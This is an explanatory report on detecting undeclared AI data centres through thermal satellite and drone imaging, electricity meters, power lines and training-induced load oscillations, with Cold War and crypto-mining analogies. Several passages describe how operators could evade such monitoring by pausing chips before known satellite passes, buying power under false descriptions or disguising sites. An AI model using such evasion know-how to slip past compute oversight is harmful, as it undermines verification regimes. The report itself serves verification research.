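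In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the Verkh Neyvinsk plant received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and detailed study of the images indicated that his estimate was about 10% too high, which implies roughly 900 MW. That figure is also an estimate by the same agency, not a meter reading, but it is based on different evidence. Reeves put the plutonium reactor at Kyshtym at 150 MW, plus or minus 30%, but cloud prevented a check by U-2. The third site used up to 100 MW. Reeves could not say what it was for, but the U-2 images showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

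In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting a good U-2 image to show a plant's use of electricity and cooling water, but experts needed months to interpret one. Reeves succeeded partly because the Soviet Union was much more open about its power industry than about its weapons programme. The government left the ten closed cities that held its nuclear facilities off its maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, but it still had to connect the plants to a grid that also served ordinary towns. A modern site with its own gas turbines could rely much less on the grid, though it would need a fuel supply.

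### Why centrifuges are harder to find

Gas centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning the gas at very high speed. They need roughly a tenth of the electricity that diffusion needs for the same work, and often less. Enrichment work comes in separative work units (SWU), and making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium, which the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon, takes about 5,200 of them. At 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a diffusion plant that did this in a year would draw an average of

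$$\frac{5{,}200 \times 2{,}500\ \text{kWh}}{8{,}760\ \text{h}} \approx 1{,}500\ \text{kW}$$

Zhang and von Hippel give 100 to 300 kilowatt-hours per SWU for centrifuges, so a centrifuge plant could do the same work with 60 to 180 kW, an amount that a single recent AI rack can draw.

The table compares two diffusion plants with two centrifuge plants, using Zhang and von Hippel's estimates and figures calculated from them. An ordinary American office building uses about 0.07 kW per square metre.

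| Plant | Method | Power (MW) | Building area (hectares) | Power per square metre (kW) | Result with the Landsat of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, United States | Diffusion | About 1,000 | 37 | 2.7 | Hot roofs clearly visible |
| Lanzhou, China | Diffusion | 86 | 3.6 | 2.4 | Not visible, but possibly switched off |
| Almelo, Netherlands | Centrifuge | 2–7 | 1.4 | 0.2–0.5 | No convincing signal |
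| Kahuta, Pakistan | Centrifuge | 0.1–0.5 | 0.07–0.11 | 0.2–0.5 | Would fill 5–10% of a pixel |

Later thermal sensors have smaller pixels, but that solves only part of the problem. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021), in *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access*, describe centrifuge plants as small, nondescript buildings that need no cooling infrastructure, which also makes them easier to put underground. They consider undeclared enrichment plants a major unsolved problem for arms control but are more optimistic about reactors. Outsiders have found several reactors during construction, before there was any heat to detect.

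Evidence from Yongbyon's centrifuge plant is mixed. CSIS used thermal images to conclude that the plant was operating before the Singapore summit of June 2018. In some other months, the thermal pattern was weak or absent even though a UN panel judged that the plant was running. CSIS cites this as a reason not to judge a plant's status from thermal images alone.

Most known centrifuge sites were discovered in other ways. An Iranian exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in 2002. Outside researchers publicly identified North Korea's Kangson site in 2018, although its main building dates from the early 2000s. *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (The Straits Times) reports that the IAEA identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon in 2026 by matching state-media photographs of Kim Jong Un's visit to satellite images of its construction. Zwirko (2026),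 in *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site*, reports that his outlet found an expansion of the older plant two months before the IAEA confirmed it in November. Nobody knows how many similar plants remain undiscovered, so these cases cannot show how often such searches succeed.

### Illegal cryptocurrency mines

Cryptocurrency mines run computers at full load day and night, and electricity is their main operating cost. Some operators steal electricity by bypassing the meter. In November 2025, Malaysia's energy ministry told parliament that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises mining cryptocurrency with stolen electricity between 2020 and August 2025. The ministry put the losses at 4.6 billion ringgit, or about $1.1 billion.

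At half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, these losses would represent about 9 terawatt-hours, or an average of nearly 200 MW across the country. If every site had operated for the whole period, each would have drawn about 13 kW. Most must have operated for less time and drawn more, perhaps tens of kilowatts. Loads this small would not stand out in national electricity statistics, but a utility can find them by comparing each local substation's metered output with the total on its customers' meters. A persistent gap suggests theft, and an inspector can search the few streets that the substation serves. By late 2025, inspection teams were also flying drones with thermal cameras over shops and houses.

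However, this method detects only electricity theft. If a mine's operator pays for all its power, the mine creates no gap between the substation's meter reading and the total from its customers' meters. The owner of an undeclared AI facility could therefore buy power under a false description, and the utility would see a large customer but no missing electricity. Malaysia's total also counts only the mines that inspectors found, so it does not show what share they missed.

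Thermal imaging can locate a strong heat source without identifying what produces it, as a British police raid showed in May 2021. West Midlands Police suspected that an industrial unit in Sandwell housed a cannabis farm. Officers had noticed frequent visitors, wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat, which would be consistent with the powerful lamps used to grow cannabis. Inside, they instead found about 100 bitcoin-mining computers. The local electricity company then discovered that the operator had been stealing power.

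The US Constitution limits how police can use thermal cameras on homes. In 1992, federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana scanned his home in Florence, Oregon, from a car and found that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They used the scan, his electricity bills and tips from informants to obtain a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the scan was itself a search and required a warrant. The ruling covers devices that are not in general public use and that reveal details of a home that police could otherwise learn only by physically entering it.

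*Kyllo* gives much less protection to an industrial site. In 1986 the Supreme Court had allowed regulators to photograph a Dow Chemical plant from the air without a warrant, and the *Kyllo* majority distinguished that case because it did not involve a home. Neither decision restricts a foreign government's satellite. *Kyllo* would matter most in a search for small numbers of chips in houses, where a warrantless thermal survey by American police would probably be unlawful.

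### Where computing fits

Like a diffusion plant, a large AI site draws hundreds of megawatts, usually for months at a time, and its output rises with the power it uses. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore helps convert power into an estimate of computing, much as kilowatt-hours per SWU does for enrichment. The conversion is less reliable for computing, because an idle or inefficient site may do far less than expected for its power draw. A load of 1,000 MW was also more distinctive in the Urals in 1958 than it is now, when many companies are building data centres of that size for ordinary business.

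Gains in efficiency could make computing harder to detect, as they did for enrichment. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the power needed for a fixed amount of computing would fall tenfold in about seven years. Enrichment plants made roughly the same saving by switching to centrifuges. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would then draw around 10 MW instead of 100 MW. Better algorithms can also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

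The largest sites will not necessarily shrink, because AI companies have so far used efficiency gains to do more computing. A country with enough enriched uranium for its weapons can stop enriching, but an AI developer usually benefits from having more computing than its rivals. Efficiency matters more for a compute-monitoring regime that sets a fixed limit in H100-equivalents, since a site just above the limit would become smaller and give off less heat every year. Even after seven years at this rate, a 10 MW site would draw 20 to 100 times as much power as Kahuta and need about five large dry coolers. It would be much closer to a diffusion plant than to a small centrifuge plant.

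An operator could also divide the chips among many buildings. Cryptocurrency mines can do this easily because each machine works almost independently, but training a large AI model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so spreading them out slows training or requires very good network links. The work of answering users' questions is easier to divide.

Data centres most resemble centrifuge enrichment plants in how quickly they can stop. Zhang and von Hippel considered a satellite pass every few days frequent enough for a diffusion plant, because such a plant takes two or three months to reach steady production of weapon-grade uranium. Small centrifuge plants may start and stop between passes, and a data centre can shed most of its load in seconds. An operator who knew that HotSat-2 passed near noon and midnight could pause the chips before each pass, losing some computing time. The coolers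 would lose most of their warmth within minutes or hours. But the pauses would create a regular pattern in the site's electricity use, which a utility could see in its meter readings.

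## Thermal observations of operating data centres

There is little published thermal evidence about working data centres. Most of it comes from SatVu and SynMax, an American company that sells satellite and drone monitoring of energy projects. Two research papers have used satellite data to measure how the ground changed after data centres opened, but their findings conflict.

### Images of single sites

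In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image, with 3.5-metre pixels, of a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) describes distinct heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and concludes that parts of the site were active while others were dormant. The company did not name the mine. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms runs a 700 MW mine in the town.

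SatVu presented the picture as near-real-time monitoring, but it was at least two years old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the picture came from HotSat-1, which failed in December 2023. SatVu's release gives no temperatures, no estimate of the site's power and no comparison with the operator's records. The contrast between warm and cold parts is still useful, because the whole site had the same weather when the satellite passed. But a cold section might have been unfinished, empty or only briefly switched off. Bitcoin mines often shut machines down when electricity is expensive.

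HotSat-2 has since imaged a data centre at Abilene, Texas, presumably the Stargate site. UP42 displays the image with a one-line caption that gives no date or interpretation. In mid-April, only weeks after the satellite reached orbit, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that Abilene was already operating at 0.6 GW. HotSat-2 was therefore launched too late to record the first buildings before they started running.

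SynMax flies drones with thermal cameras that can show individual cooling units. Its *Vulcan Weekly Research* covers a flight over Abilene, its *Vulcan Holiday Update* (2025) covers two groups of buildings at Aldie, Virginia, and its *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) covers a site at Vineland, New Jersey, belonging to the cloud company Nebius. The table lists what the two companies published.

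| Site | Capacity (MW) | Sensor and date | What the images showed | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine, Rockdale | 700, if it is Riot's | HotSat-1, 2023 | Warm chillers, transformers and electrical yards | Partly active, partly dormant |
| Data centre, Abilene | Not given | HotSat-2, 2026 | No description published | None published |
| Stargate Abilene, Units 1 and 2 | 120 each | Drone, late 2025 | All outdoor heat exchangers warm | Both running AI workloads |
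| Microsoft, Aldie, two units | 30 each | Drone, 16 December 2025 | Construction in progress | Unfinished, so opening delayed |
| Amazon, Aldie, two units | 29 each | Drone, 16 December 2025 | Backup generators under test | Built but not fully operational |
| Nebius, Vineland, DC01 | 50 | Drone, 9 March 2026 | Rooftop cooling units uniformly cold | Not operating |
| Nebius, Vineland, DC02 | 50 | Drone, 9 March 2026 | Steel frame, with some wall panels | Under construction |

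The Abilene flight produced the best published thermal observation of a working liquid-cooled AI site. SynMax found that all the outdoor heat exchangers for the two finished buildings were warm, along with pumps and controls. This fits the expectation that liquid cooling moves most of the heat signature to equipment outside the building.

However, SynMax already knew that the site was operating. Crusoe, the company that built it, had announced that it became operational on 30 September 2025, while the project-tracking company Industrial Information Resources (IIR) gave the date as 31 July. A single flight months later could confirm that the cooling equipment was warm but could not show which date was right. Epoch AI's current listing of the site as operational is not a fully separate check either, because its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* bases its capacity timeline partly on company disclosures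 and drone imagery.

Vineland is a better test because the thermal images contradicted a public listing, which showed DC01 as operational since October 2025. A photograph would have shown the cooling equipment in place, but the equipment was cold, so SynMax concluded that the building had not been switched on. SynMax had also not yet classed DC01 as complete in its satellite monitoring, and the earliest opening date from its model of construction times was 24 December. The finding is plausible but unverified, as SynMax cites no confirmation from Nebius or the electricity supplier.

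DC01 is the only case in the table where thermal imaging revealed something that an ordinary close-up photograph probably would have missed. The same listing described DC02 as operational when it was still a steel frame, which an ordinary photograph could show. At Aldie, SynMax had itself marked the two Microsoft units as complete from satellite monitoring, and changed their status after drone images showed they were still under construction.

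### What warm and cold equipment can prove

SynMax treats warm heat exchangers as proof of active computing and cold ones as proof that a site is idle or offline. The Abilene images show that equipment inside was using electricity and that the cooling system was removing the heat. They don't show which chips were running or whether the work was AI training. SynMax nevertheless describes the images as definitive evidence of AI workloads on a particular Nvidia system. It knew which hardware to expect because Crusoe had announced it.

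Testing can also warm the heat exchangers before a site opens. SynMax expects the first heat from Abilene's next two buildings to come from commissioning, with intermittent or partial signals before the handover. A single warm image from that period would satisfy SynMax's rule for active computing. Repeated flights would help distinguish testing from computing, because commissioning tests usually start and stop, while a working AI site tends to stay warm for weeks.

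The location of heat within a site can also help show whether a data centre is operating. The Amazon units at Aldie had generators running under load, which SynMax correctly interpreted as testing rather than normal operation. SynMax expected both units to meet their listed opening date of 31 December, but cites no later flight that would confirm this. An analyst with 100-metre pixels could not have distinguished the generators from the cooling equipment and might have concluded that the data centres were open.

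The uniformly cold units at DC01 are fairly strong evidence that the building was not rejecting much heat through them, because some should otherwise have been warm and a drone camera can detect differences of well under 1 K. The same reasoning would fail for a cooling tower on a dry summer day or for a site that was sending its heat to a district-heating network, so SynMax's rule works best for dry coolers and air-cooled chillers.

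SatVu makes broader claims than its published images support. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) offers investors proof that a site has opened, often days or weeks before an announcement, but gives no dated example of a data centre where this happened. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", although SatVu's camera cannot see the ground through cloud. A company executive told Payload that thermal images show what is happening "underneath the structure", but the images show only the outside surfaces, from which an analyst may be able to infer what is happening inside.

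A campus can run hotter than others because a cooler is faulty or because the operator has slowed the fans to save electricity, so surface temperatures alone can't show whether it is less efficient. To judge that, an analyst would also need the site's electricity use and computing load.

### Checking a known site and finding an unknown one

SatVu and SynMax knew where each site was before they took its image. Rockdale and Abilene are among the most widely reported computing sites in the United States, and IIR listed the buildings at Aldie and Vineland. SynMax says its satellite monitoring covers more than 95% of the data-centre capacity that IIR lists, or nearly 200 GW, mostly in future projects. That figure does not measure how many facilities are missing from the list.

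The drone programme is much smaller. SynMax schedules one or two thermal flights a week, mostly at sites that customers suggest. The flights are practical for checking whether a site has opened late, but searching even one industrial region without leads would be very slow, and foreign governments would rarely allow the flights.

Finding undeclared data centres also requires far greater accuracy than checking whether a known one is running. Suppose an analyst classifies sites correctly 95% of the time. If a known data centre is equally likely to be on or off and the analyst judges it to be on, there is a 95% chance that it is on. If the analyst searches a region with 10 undeclared data centres and 10,000 other warm industrial sites with the same accuracy, they would find 9 or 10 of the data centres but would also wrongly flag about 500 other sites. Fewer than 2% of the flagged sites would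 be data centres.

These figures are illustrative, and an analyst could reduce the false alarms by using photographs or electricity records. To test discovery, researchers would give analysts a region without any addresses, then count the data centres they found, the ones they missed and the other sites they wrongly flagged. The SatVu and SynMax observations don't include these counts. The companies also choose which results to publish, so their published successes can't be used to estimate a success rate, even for activity checks.

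### A study that reported warming up to 10 km away

Free satellite images go back decades, so researchers can use them to compare many data centres before and after opening. The most widely reported attempt is *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March 2026. The researchers began with more than 11,000 data-centre locations and kept 8,472 outside dense urban areas. After removing problematic readings and outliers, they had 6,733 data points. A CNN report, *Scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centers* (Paddison, 2026), gives the number of sites as more than 6,000.

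They used surface temperatures from MODIS, an instrument on NASA satellites, for 2004 to 2024. The data had gaps filled in and a grid of 500-metre pixels. For each location, they averaged the readings by month, removed seasonal effects and compared the temperature at opening with the average over previous months. Their main calculation can be written as

$$\Delta T = T_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{-j}$$

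where $T_0$ is the average surface temperature in the month of opening, $T_{-j}$ is the temperature $j$ months earlier, and $k$ is the number of earlier months. With $k = 60$, or five years, the average increase was 2.07 °C. Individual increases ranged from 0.3 to 9.1 °C. Marinoni and colleagues repeated the calculation in rings around the sites and found an average increase of 1 °C as far as 4.5 km away, with some warming up to 10 km. They attributed this to heat from the data centres.

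The study compares each site with its own past and describes no control sites. Warming from any other change over the same period, such as new roads, new warehouses or drier fields, would therefore be counted as warming from the data centre. Excluding dense cities only reduces this problem, because developers often build data centres where other construction is under way. A stronger study would compare each site with similar land nearby and with new warehouses that have few computers.

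The size of the effect is the bigger difficulty. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, describes the sample as mostly older facilities of around 10–20 MW, although the preprint calls them AI hyperscalers, a term for very large AI data centres. A circle with a radius of 4.5 km covers about 64 million square metres. If the ground lost heat only by radiation, at about 6 watts per square metre for each kelvin, keeping that area 1 K warmer would take about 380 MW, or 19 to 38 times the output of a 10–20 MW data centre. The ground also loses heat to the air, so the true requirement would be higher.

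The preprint's regional examples, such as a rise of about 2 °C that it links to data centres in Aragón, in north-eastern Spain, imply even more heat. Aragón covers about 47,700 square kilometres, so by the same calculation, warming it by 2 °C would take roughly 570 GW of heat. That is about 28 times the combined capacity of all the AI data centres in Epoch AI's worldwide database, so waste heat from Aragón's data centres cannot have warmed the whole region by that much.

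The sharpness of the temperature jump is also odd. Marinoni and colleagues found a clear jump when the data centres began operating, and took it as evidence that the computers were responsible. But as Judge notes, operators bring data centres up to power gradually. The land changes earlier, when builders clear the site and put up the roof. Neither process should produce a sharp jump in the opening month when averaged over thousands of sites, and errors in the opening dates would blur a jump further. An error in the data processing is one possible explanation.

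Another warning sign is that the results show every site warming by at least 0.3 °C. Ordinary weather can easily make one month a degree or more cooler than the average of earlier years, even after seasonal correction. Among thousands of sites, at least some should have been cooler in the month their data centre opened.

Background climate warming probably explains only a small part of the 2 °C increase. CNN reported that the researchers had filtered it out, but the preprint describes only correcting for seasons, removing bad readings and excluding dense urban areas. When the researchers lengthened the comparison period from one year to ten, the average increase rose from 2.03 to 2.12 °C. This change moved the midpoint of the period back by about four and a half years, so the extra 0.09 °C corresponds to roughly 0.2 °C per decade, close to the rate of global warming.

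### A study that found almost no warming from servers

In November 2026, Jiawei Jing published a study in *Environmental Research Letters* that contradicts the preprint. Harper (2026) summarises it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing used 13 years of thermal satellite images of 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. The study compared operating facilities with control sites and separated daytime and night-time readings.

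The ground became 1.8–2.2 °C cooler during the day after development, because the new roofs reflected more sunlight than the fields or open land they replaced. At night, when waste heat should be easier to detect, the temperature barely changed directly over the facilities and rose by less than 0.3 °C across the wider cluster. Jing also calculated that data centres would have to release 6 to 43 times more heat than they do to cause the regional warming in the earlier study.

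The daytime result may rest mainly on one site rather than 12. According to HeadTopics' *New Study Debunks Data Center Heat Island Theory Amid AI Expansion Debate*, a strongly partisan article, the strongest analysis and the cooling figure come from one primary site where construction and operation were clearly separate. The article also puts the cluster's night warming at about 0.20 °C, concentrated earlier in the night, when roofs and paving are still releasing the day's heat.

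Jing checked other places with dry and continental climates. According to Harper, the surfaces there warmed at night during construction, before anyone had installed the servers, much as they would around a new warehouse. This is good evidence that not all warming after construction comes from computing. Jing did find that in dry climates, the air within a few hundred metres downwind of concentrated exhaust vents could be up to 1 °C warmer, though a thermal satellite would barely detect that air directly.

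Jing works for the Makuhari Development Corporation, whose name suggests a property developer that could have an interest in showing that data centres do not heat their surroundings. Readers need not trust the company to accept the study's conclusion about waste heat, because anyone can check whether the facilities produce enough energy to do so. The daytime cooling is harder to generalise, because a different roof, or forest instead of cropland before construction, could change its size or reverse it.

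Others had criticised the preprint before Jing's study appeared. Judge, writing for Uptime Institute, argued that the concrete roofs and car parks of data centres could account for the 2 °C without any waste heat. Uptime Institute sells certification and training to data-centre operators, so it also has a commercial connection to the industry. Futurism reports that the writer Andy Masley made a similar argument about sunlight on buildings and relied on an AI model for part of his analysis.

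These explanations account better for warming at the site itself than in its surroundings. A 10-hectare site covers less than 0.2% of a circle with a radius of 4.5 km, so its roof and car park cannot heat the whole circle by 1 °C either. Development across the wider area might explain some of the warming, and a processing error might explain more. Marinoni and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to Jing. On present evidence, Jing's account of waste heat is much more credible than theirs, but nobody has fully explained how Marinoni and colleagues obtained such a large and consistent increase.

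### Separating a new building from a working one

Construction alone can change surface temperature, so a change after a data centre is built is not evidence that it is running. Dark paving can warm the land and a pale roof can cool it, whether or not the servers are on. Thermal images from three stages would help to separate the effects of construction and operation: the undeveloped land, the finished building before it starts operating, and the building in operation. The change between the first two stages is the effect of construction. Any further change at night is more likely to come from equipment, provided that the weather is similar or the analyst has a good control site.

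DC01 at Vineland would be a suitable place to compare cold and running cooling equipment, since SynMax's images from March 2026 show its cooling units installed but cold. A second flight after the building opened would record the same surfaces, with the same paint and roof. Abilene is another option, because SynMax found builders installing heat exchangers on two more units beside the working ones. Once the new exchangers were in place, a single flight could have recorded warm and cold equipment in the same wind and air temperature, but SynMax describes thermal readings only for the units in operation.

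A large survey may find nothing where a drone detects obvious heat, because the survey's pixels cover much more ground. If a 20 MW site's coolers are 15 K warmer than their surroundings, as in the earlier examples, they would warm a Landsat pixel by up to 1.5 K, but one of Marinoni and colleagues' 500-metre pixels by only about 0.06 K.

A data centre can have an obvious hot spot a few metres across and still cause a negligible temperature change in a large pixel. Jing tested whether waste heat warmed the land, not whether a warm cooler could be seen. The studies of average ground temperature therefore do not show that working data centres are invisible to thermal sensors.

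The night result near Tokyo suggests some caution about the 15 K assumption. At the earlier ratio of 500 square metres per 10 MW, a building rejecting 50 MW would have 2,500 square metres of warm surface. Spread over four Landsat pixels, that surface would make each about 0.9 K warmer, which a careful comparison might detect. A smaller change could mean that the building was lightly loaded, used cooling towers, or had coolers less than 15 K above their surroundings. Harper gives no electrical loads for the 12 facilities, so the summary isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

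### Comparing thermal readings with metered power

No published study appears to compare thermal images of a data centre with its metered electricity use. The closest example is Bernstein's work on the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant, where he had operating records but only two analysed images. SynMax and SatVu compare warm equipment with announcements, project listings or other parts of the same site. These comparisons can suggest that a building is on, but they cannot show whether it is at 30% or 90% of capacity.

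Measuring how a site's thermal signal changes with load would require repeated images of one site at several known loads, along with the outdoor temperature, wind speed, fan speed and number of coolers in use. A bitcoin mine might be a convenient place for a first trial, because its operator can switch off groups of machines for an hour without interrupting customers.

No study appears to have compared the thermal signatures of different cooling types at similar loads. Marinoni and colleagues combined all their sites, and the examples from SatVu and SynMax differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of cooling. The Abilene images suggest that closed-loop liquid cooling can leave a clear signal at outdoor heat exchangers. Comparing Abilene with a site that uses cooling towers and one that sells its heat would require observations in both winter and summer, because the expected contrast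 can disappear or reverse between seasons.

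## Detecting a facility by its electricity draw

A thermal image captures only a small part of a site's heat, but an electricity meter records almost all the electricity a grid-connected site uses. The readings are hard to get because the meter belongs to the utility. Without them, an observer can estimate the site's capacity from its power lines, look for disturbances it causes on the grid, or watch the heat and exhaust of any generators beside it.

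### Meter readings and who can get them

A large customer's meter typically records energy use in intervals of 15 minutes to an hour. The utility can read it at any time, and the host government can usually obtain the readings. A foreign government needs the host's consent or a covert source. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes energy monitoring as something a state could do without the suspected country's approval, either by stealing grid data or by measuring the grid with its own devices. Such a device could be a magnetic sensor near a power line. A line carrying 1,000 amperes produces a field of several microteslas 20 metres away, which a cheap sensor can measure, but an agent would have to put the sensor there.

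According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the pattern to look for is a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. An office building uses far more power at noon than at midnight, while a training run continues around the clock for weeks. The load from answering users' questions partly follows their waking hours, although an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work.

Wasil and colleagues suggest converting a site's energy use into the number of calculations it could have done. Suppose a meter shows that a site with a PUE of 1.2 averaged 120 MW for 30 days, so its IT equipment averaged 100 MW. At the 8 to 13 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents of today's largest sites, it would hold between 77,000 and 125,000 H100-equivalents. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and training often achieves 25–50% of that peak. The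 total is then

$$C = N \times 10^{15} \times u \times 2.6\times10^{6}\ \text{s}$$

where $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents and $u$ is the fraction of peak speed achieved. This gives anything from 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The highest estimate is about three times the lowest, even though the meter reading is exact. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

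They also cite a precedent from economics, where researchers have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether officials exaggerated the growth. However, national totals don't help find one data centre. A site that draws 100 MW all year uses about 0.9 terawatt-hours, less than 0.01% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China consumes annually. The analyst needs readings for a district, a substation or a single customer.

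### How cooling changes the total

Two sites with the same chips can have quite different meter readings. The table uses illustrative figures to compare an air-cooled site with a liquid-cooled one. The liquid-cooled site has no chillers, and its IT power is lower because its servers have no fans. The last column adds heat pumps that deliver 80 MW to a heating network at a COP of 4.

| Power draw (MW) | Air-cooled, with chillers | Liquid-cooled, with dry coolers | Liquid-cooled, with heat pumps running |
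|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Heat pumps | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 140 | 105 | 125 |
| Total divided by IT power | 1.40 | 1.11 | 1.32 |

An analyst who assumed a PUE of 1.4 for the liquid-cooled site would estimate 75 MW of IT power from a reading of 105 MW, which is about a fifth too low. The same assumption would give 89 MW in winter, when the heat pumps are running, but this is closer to the true figure only by coincidence. If the heating company owned the pumps and metered them separately, the data centre's reading would stay at 105 MW.

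The ratios in the table are realistic. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) puts the servers' share of a data centre's electricity at 60–90%, so the total is 1.1 to 1.7 times server power. A liquid-cooled site without chillers draws less power for the same computing, but it fits the expected flat pattern better because its load barely rises on hot afternoons.

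### Other loads that run day and night

Many businesses other than AI companies draw power around the clock. The table lists their usual patterns and evidence that could distinguish them from an AI site.

| Load | Usual pattern | Distinguishing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelter | Nearly flat, often hundreds of megawatts | Deliveries of alumina, shipments of metal |
| Chip factory | Nearly flat | Chemical and gas supplies, large workforce |
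| Paper mill or chemical plant | Mostly flat, with maintenance shutdowns | Raw materials, steam |
| Cold store | Continuous, higher in warm weather | Lorry traffic, usually a much smaller load |
| Large hospital | High at night, higher by day | Patients and staff, usually a much smaller load |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Flat, with cuts when electricity is expensive | Machines work independently, so their power does not rise and fall in step |

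Cryptocurrency mines are the closest match to AI sites. The 137 US mines that the Energy Information Administration (EIA) identified average 75 MW of capacity, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that some reach 500 MW. Both mines and AI sites can be windowless buildings full of processors, with similar coolers outside.

Utility records are most useful for producing a list of candidates, because most of the evidence that distinguishes data centres from other large electricity users comes from sources other than the meter. A utility also knows what business each customer claims to be in. A 50 MW draw would justify a visit to a "furniture warehouse" but might not justify one to a "metals plant", which is why Wasil and colleagues expect violators to disguise data centres as other energy-intensive facilities.

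The list would be long even if it contained only data centres. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated, with 70% confidence, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this was probably too low because it missed company-owned and Chinese sites. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it predates the largest AI sites. The 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database average about 200 MW. Nobody appears to have published a newer worldwide count above 10 MW. The International Energy Agency's figure of more than 11,000 data centres in early 2024, cited by Krajacic and colleagues, includes sites of every size.

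### Capacity read from lines and transformers

Anyone with a sharp satellite photograph can study a site's electrical connection without the host state's cooperation. The spacing of the wires and the height of the towers suggest the line's voltage, and the thickness and number of the wires suggest how much current it can carry. The power of a three-phase line, the usual kind, is

$$P = \sqrt{3}\,V I \cos\varphi$$

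where $V$ is the voltage between two wires, $I$ is the current in each, and $\cos\varphi$ is the power factor, which is close to 1 for a modern data centre. A 230,000-volt line that can carry 1,500 amperes could deliver about 570 MW at a power factor of 0.95.

A substation's transformers often limit how much power a site can draw. If the substation has four transformers rated at 100 megavolt-amperes each and the operator keeps one as a spare, the other three can supply about 285 MW at a power factor of 0.95. The site probably cannot draw more than that from the grid for long.

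This figure is the most power the site could draw from the grid. The site might use half of it, or none if the chips have not arrived. Developers often build a substation with later phases in mind, and one substation can serve several customers. The site's total power use can also be higher than this figure if it has its own generators. Charles Reeves's work on Soviet atomic plants shows that a grid's layout can help produce good estimates, but he spent months combining it with other sources.

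A thermal image of a facility's transformers can slightly narrow the range of estimates for its power draw. A transformer loses some energy as heat whenever it is switched on, and its other losses grow with the square of the current. For example, a 100 megavolt-ampere transformer might lose 50 kW in its core at any load and 300 kW in its windings at full load. At half load the winding loss falls to 75 kW, so the total drops from 350 kW to 125 kW. A transformer much warmer than an identical neighbour is therefore probably carrying more load. But its fans may start and stop automatically, so the casing's temperature can't be converted directly into megawatts.

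### How training makes the load swing

An AI site's power draw can be almost constant from hour to hour and still swing sharply within a second. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, attributes these swings to the way GPUs work in step during training. In a large training run, tens of thousands of GPUs each process a different share of the data, then combine their results before any of them can begin the next step. Each GPU uses close to its maximum power while calculating, but little more than its idle power while exchanging results. Power drops in a similar way when the run pauses to save a copy of the model.

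GPUs training a model together pause to communicate at nearly the same time, so their changes in power add up instead of cancelling out. An H100's power drops by 80% almost instantly when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks. Choukse and colleagues recorded the power of H100 racks during a large training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or between one cycle every five seconds and three cycles every second. They write that swings at this scale can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, but their published measurement is from racks, not a whole site's grid connection.

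Measurements from whole sites have been scarce. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) models the load because data from the newest data centres were not public. Some of the most dramatic figures for swings in load come from people who sell equipment to manage them. In Malik (2026), *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, for example, the founder of a company that works on small local power grids says that half of a one-gigawatt site's load can switch on and off every few seconds.

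The rhythm matters for detection because it is the most specific electrical sign of AI training. Krajacic and colleagues represent it as a load that alternates between two levels. If the levels differ by $2P_f$ and the load spends a fraction $D$ of each cycle at the higher one, the swing contains a wave at the basic frequency and weaker waves at its multiples. The size of the wave at $h$ times the basic frequency is

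$$A_h = \frac{4P_f}{h\pi}\,|\sin(h\pi D)|$$

Suppose a site's power draw alternates between 100 and 50 MW, spending half a second at each level. $P_f$ is then 25 MW, and the wave at 1 hertz has an amplitude of about 32 MW. The next wave, at 3 hertz, has an amplitude of about 11 MW. If the GPUs pause for only a tenth of each one-second cycle, the amplitude of the 1-hertz wave falls to about 10 MW.

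An analyst can detect a steady rhythm even when it is weak, because combining many minutes of recording cancels most random fluctuations. An electric arc furnace, which melts scrap steel, also produces large swings, but they are irregular. Answering users' questions produces smaller swings than training because fewer servers work in step, so a site used only for answering questions might show no clear rhythm.

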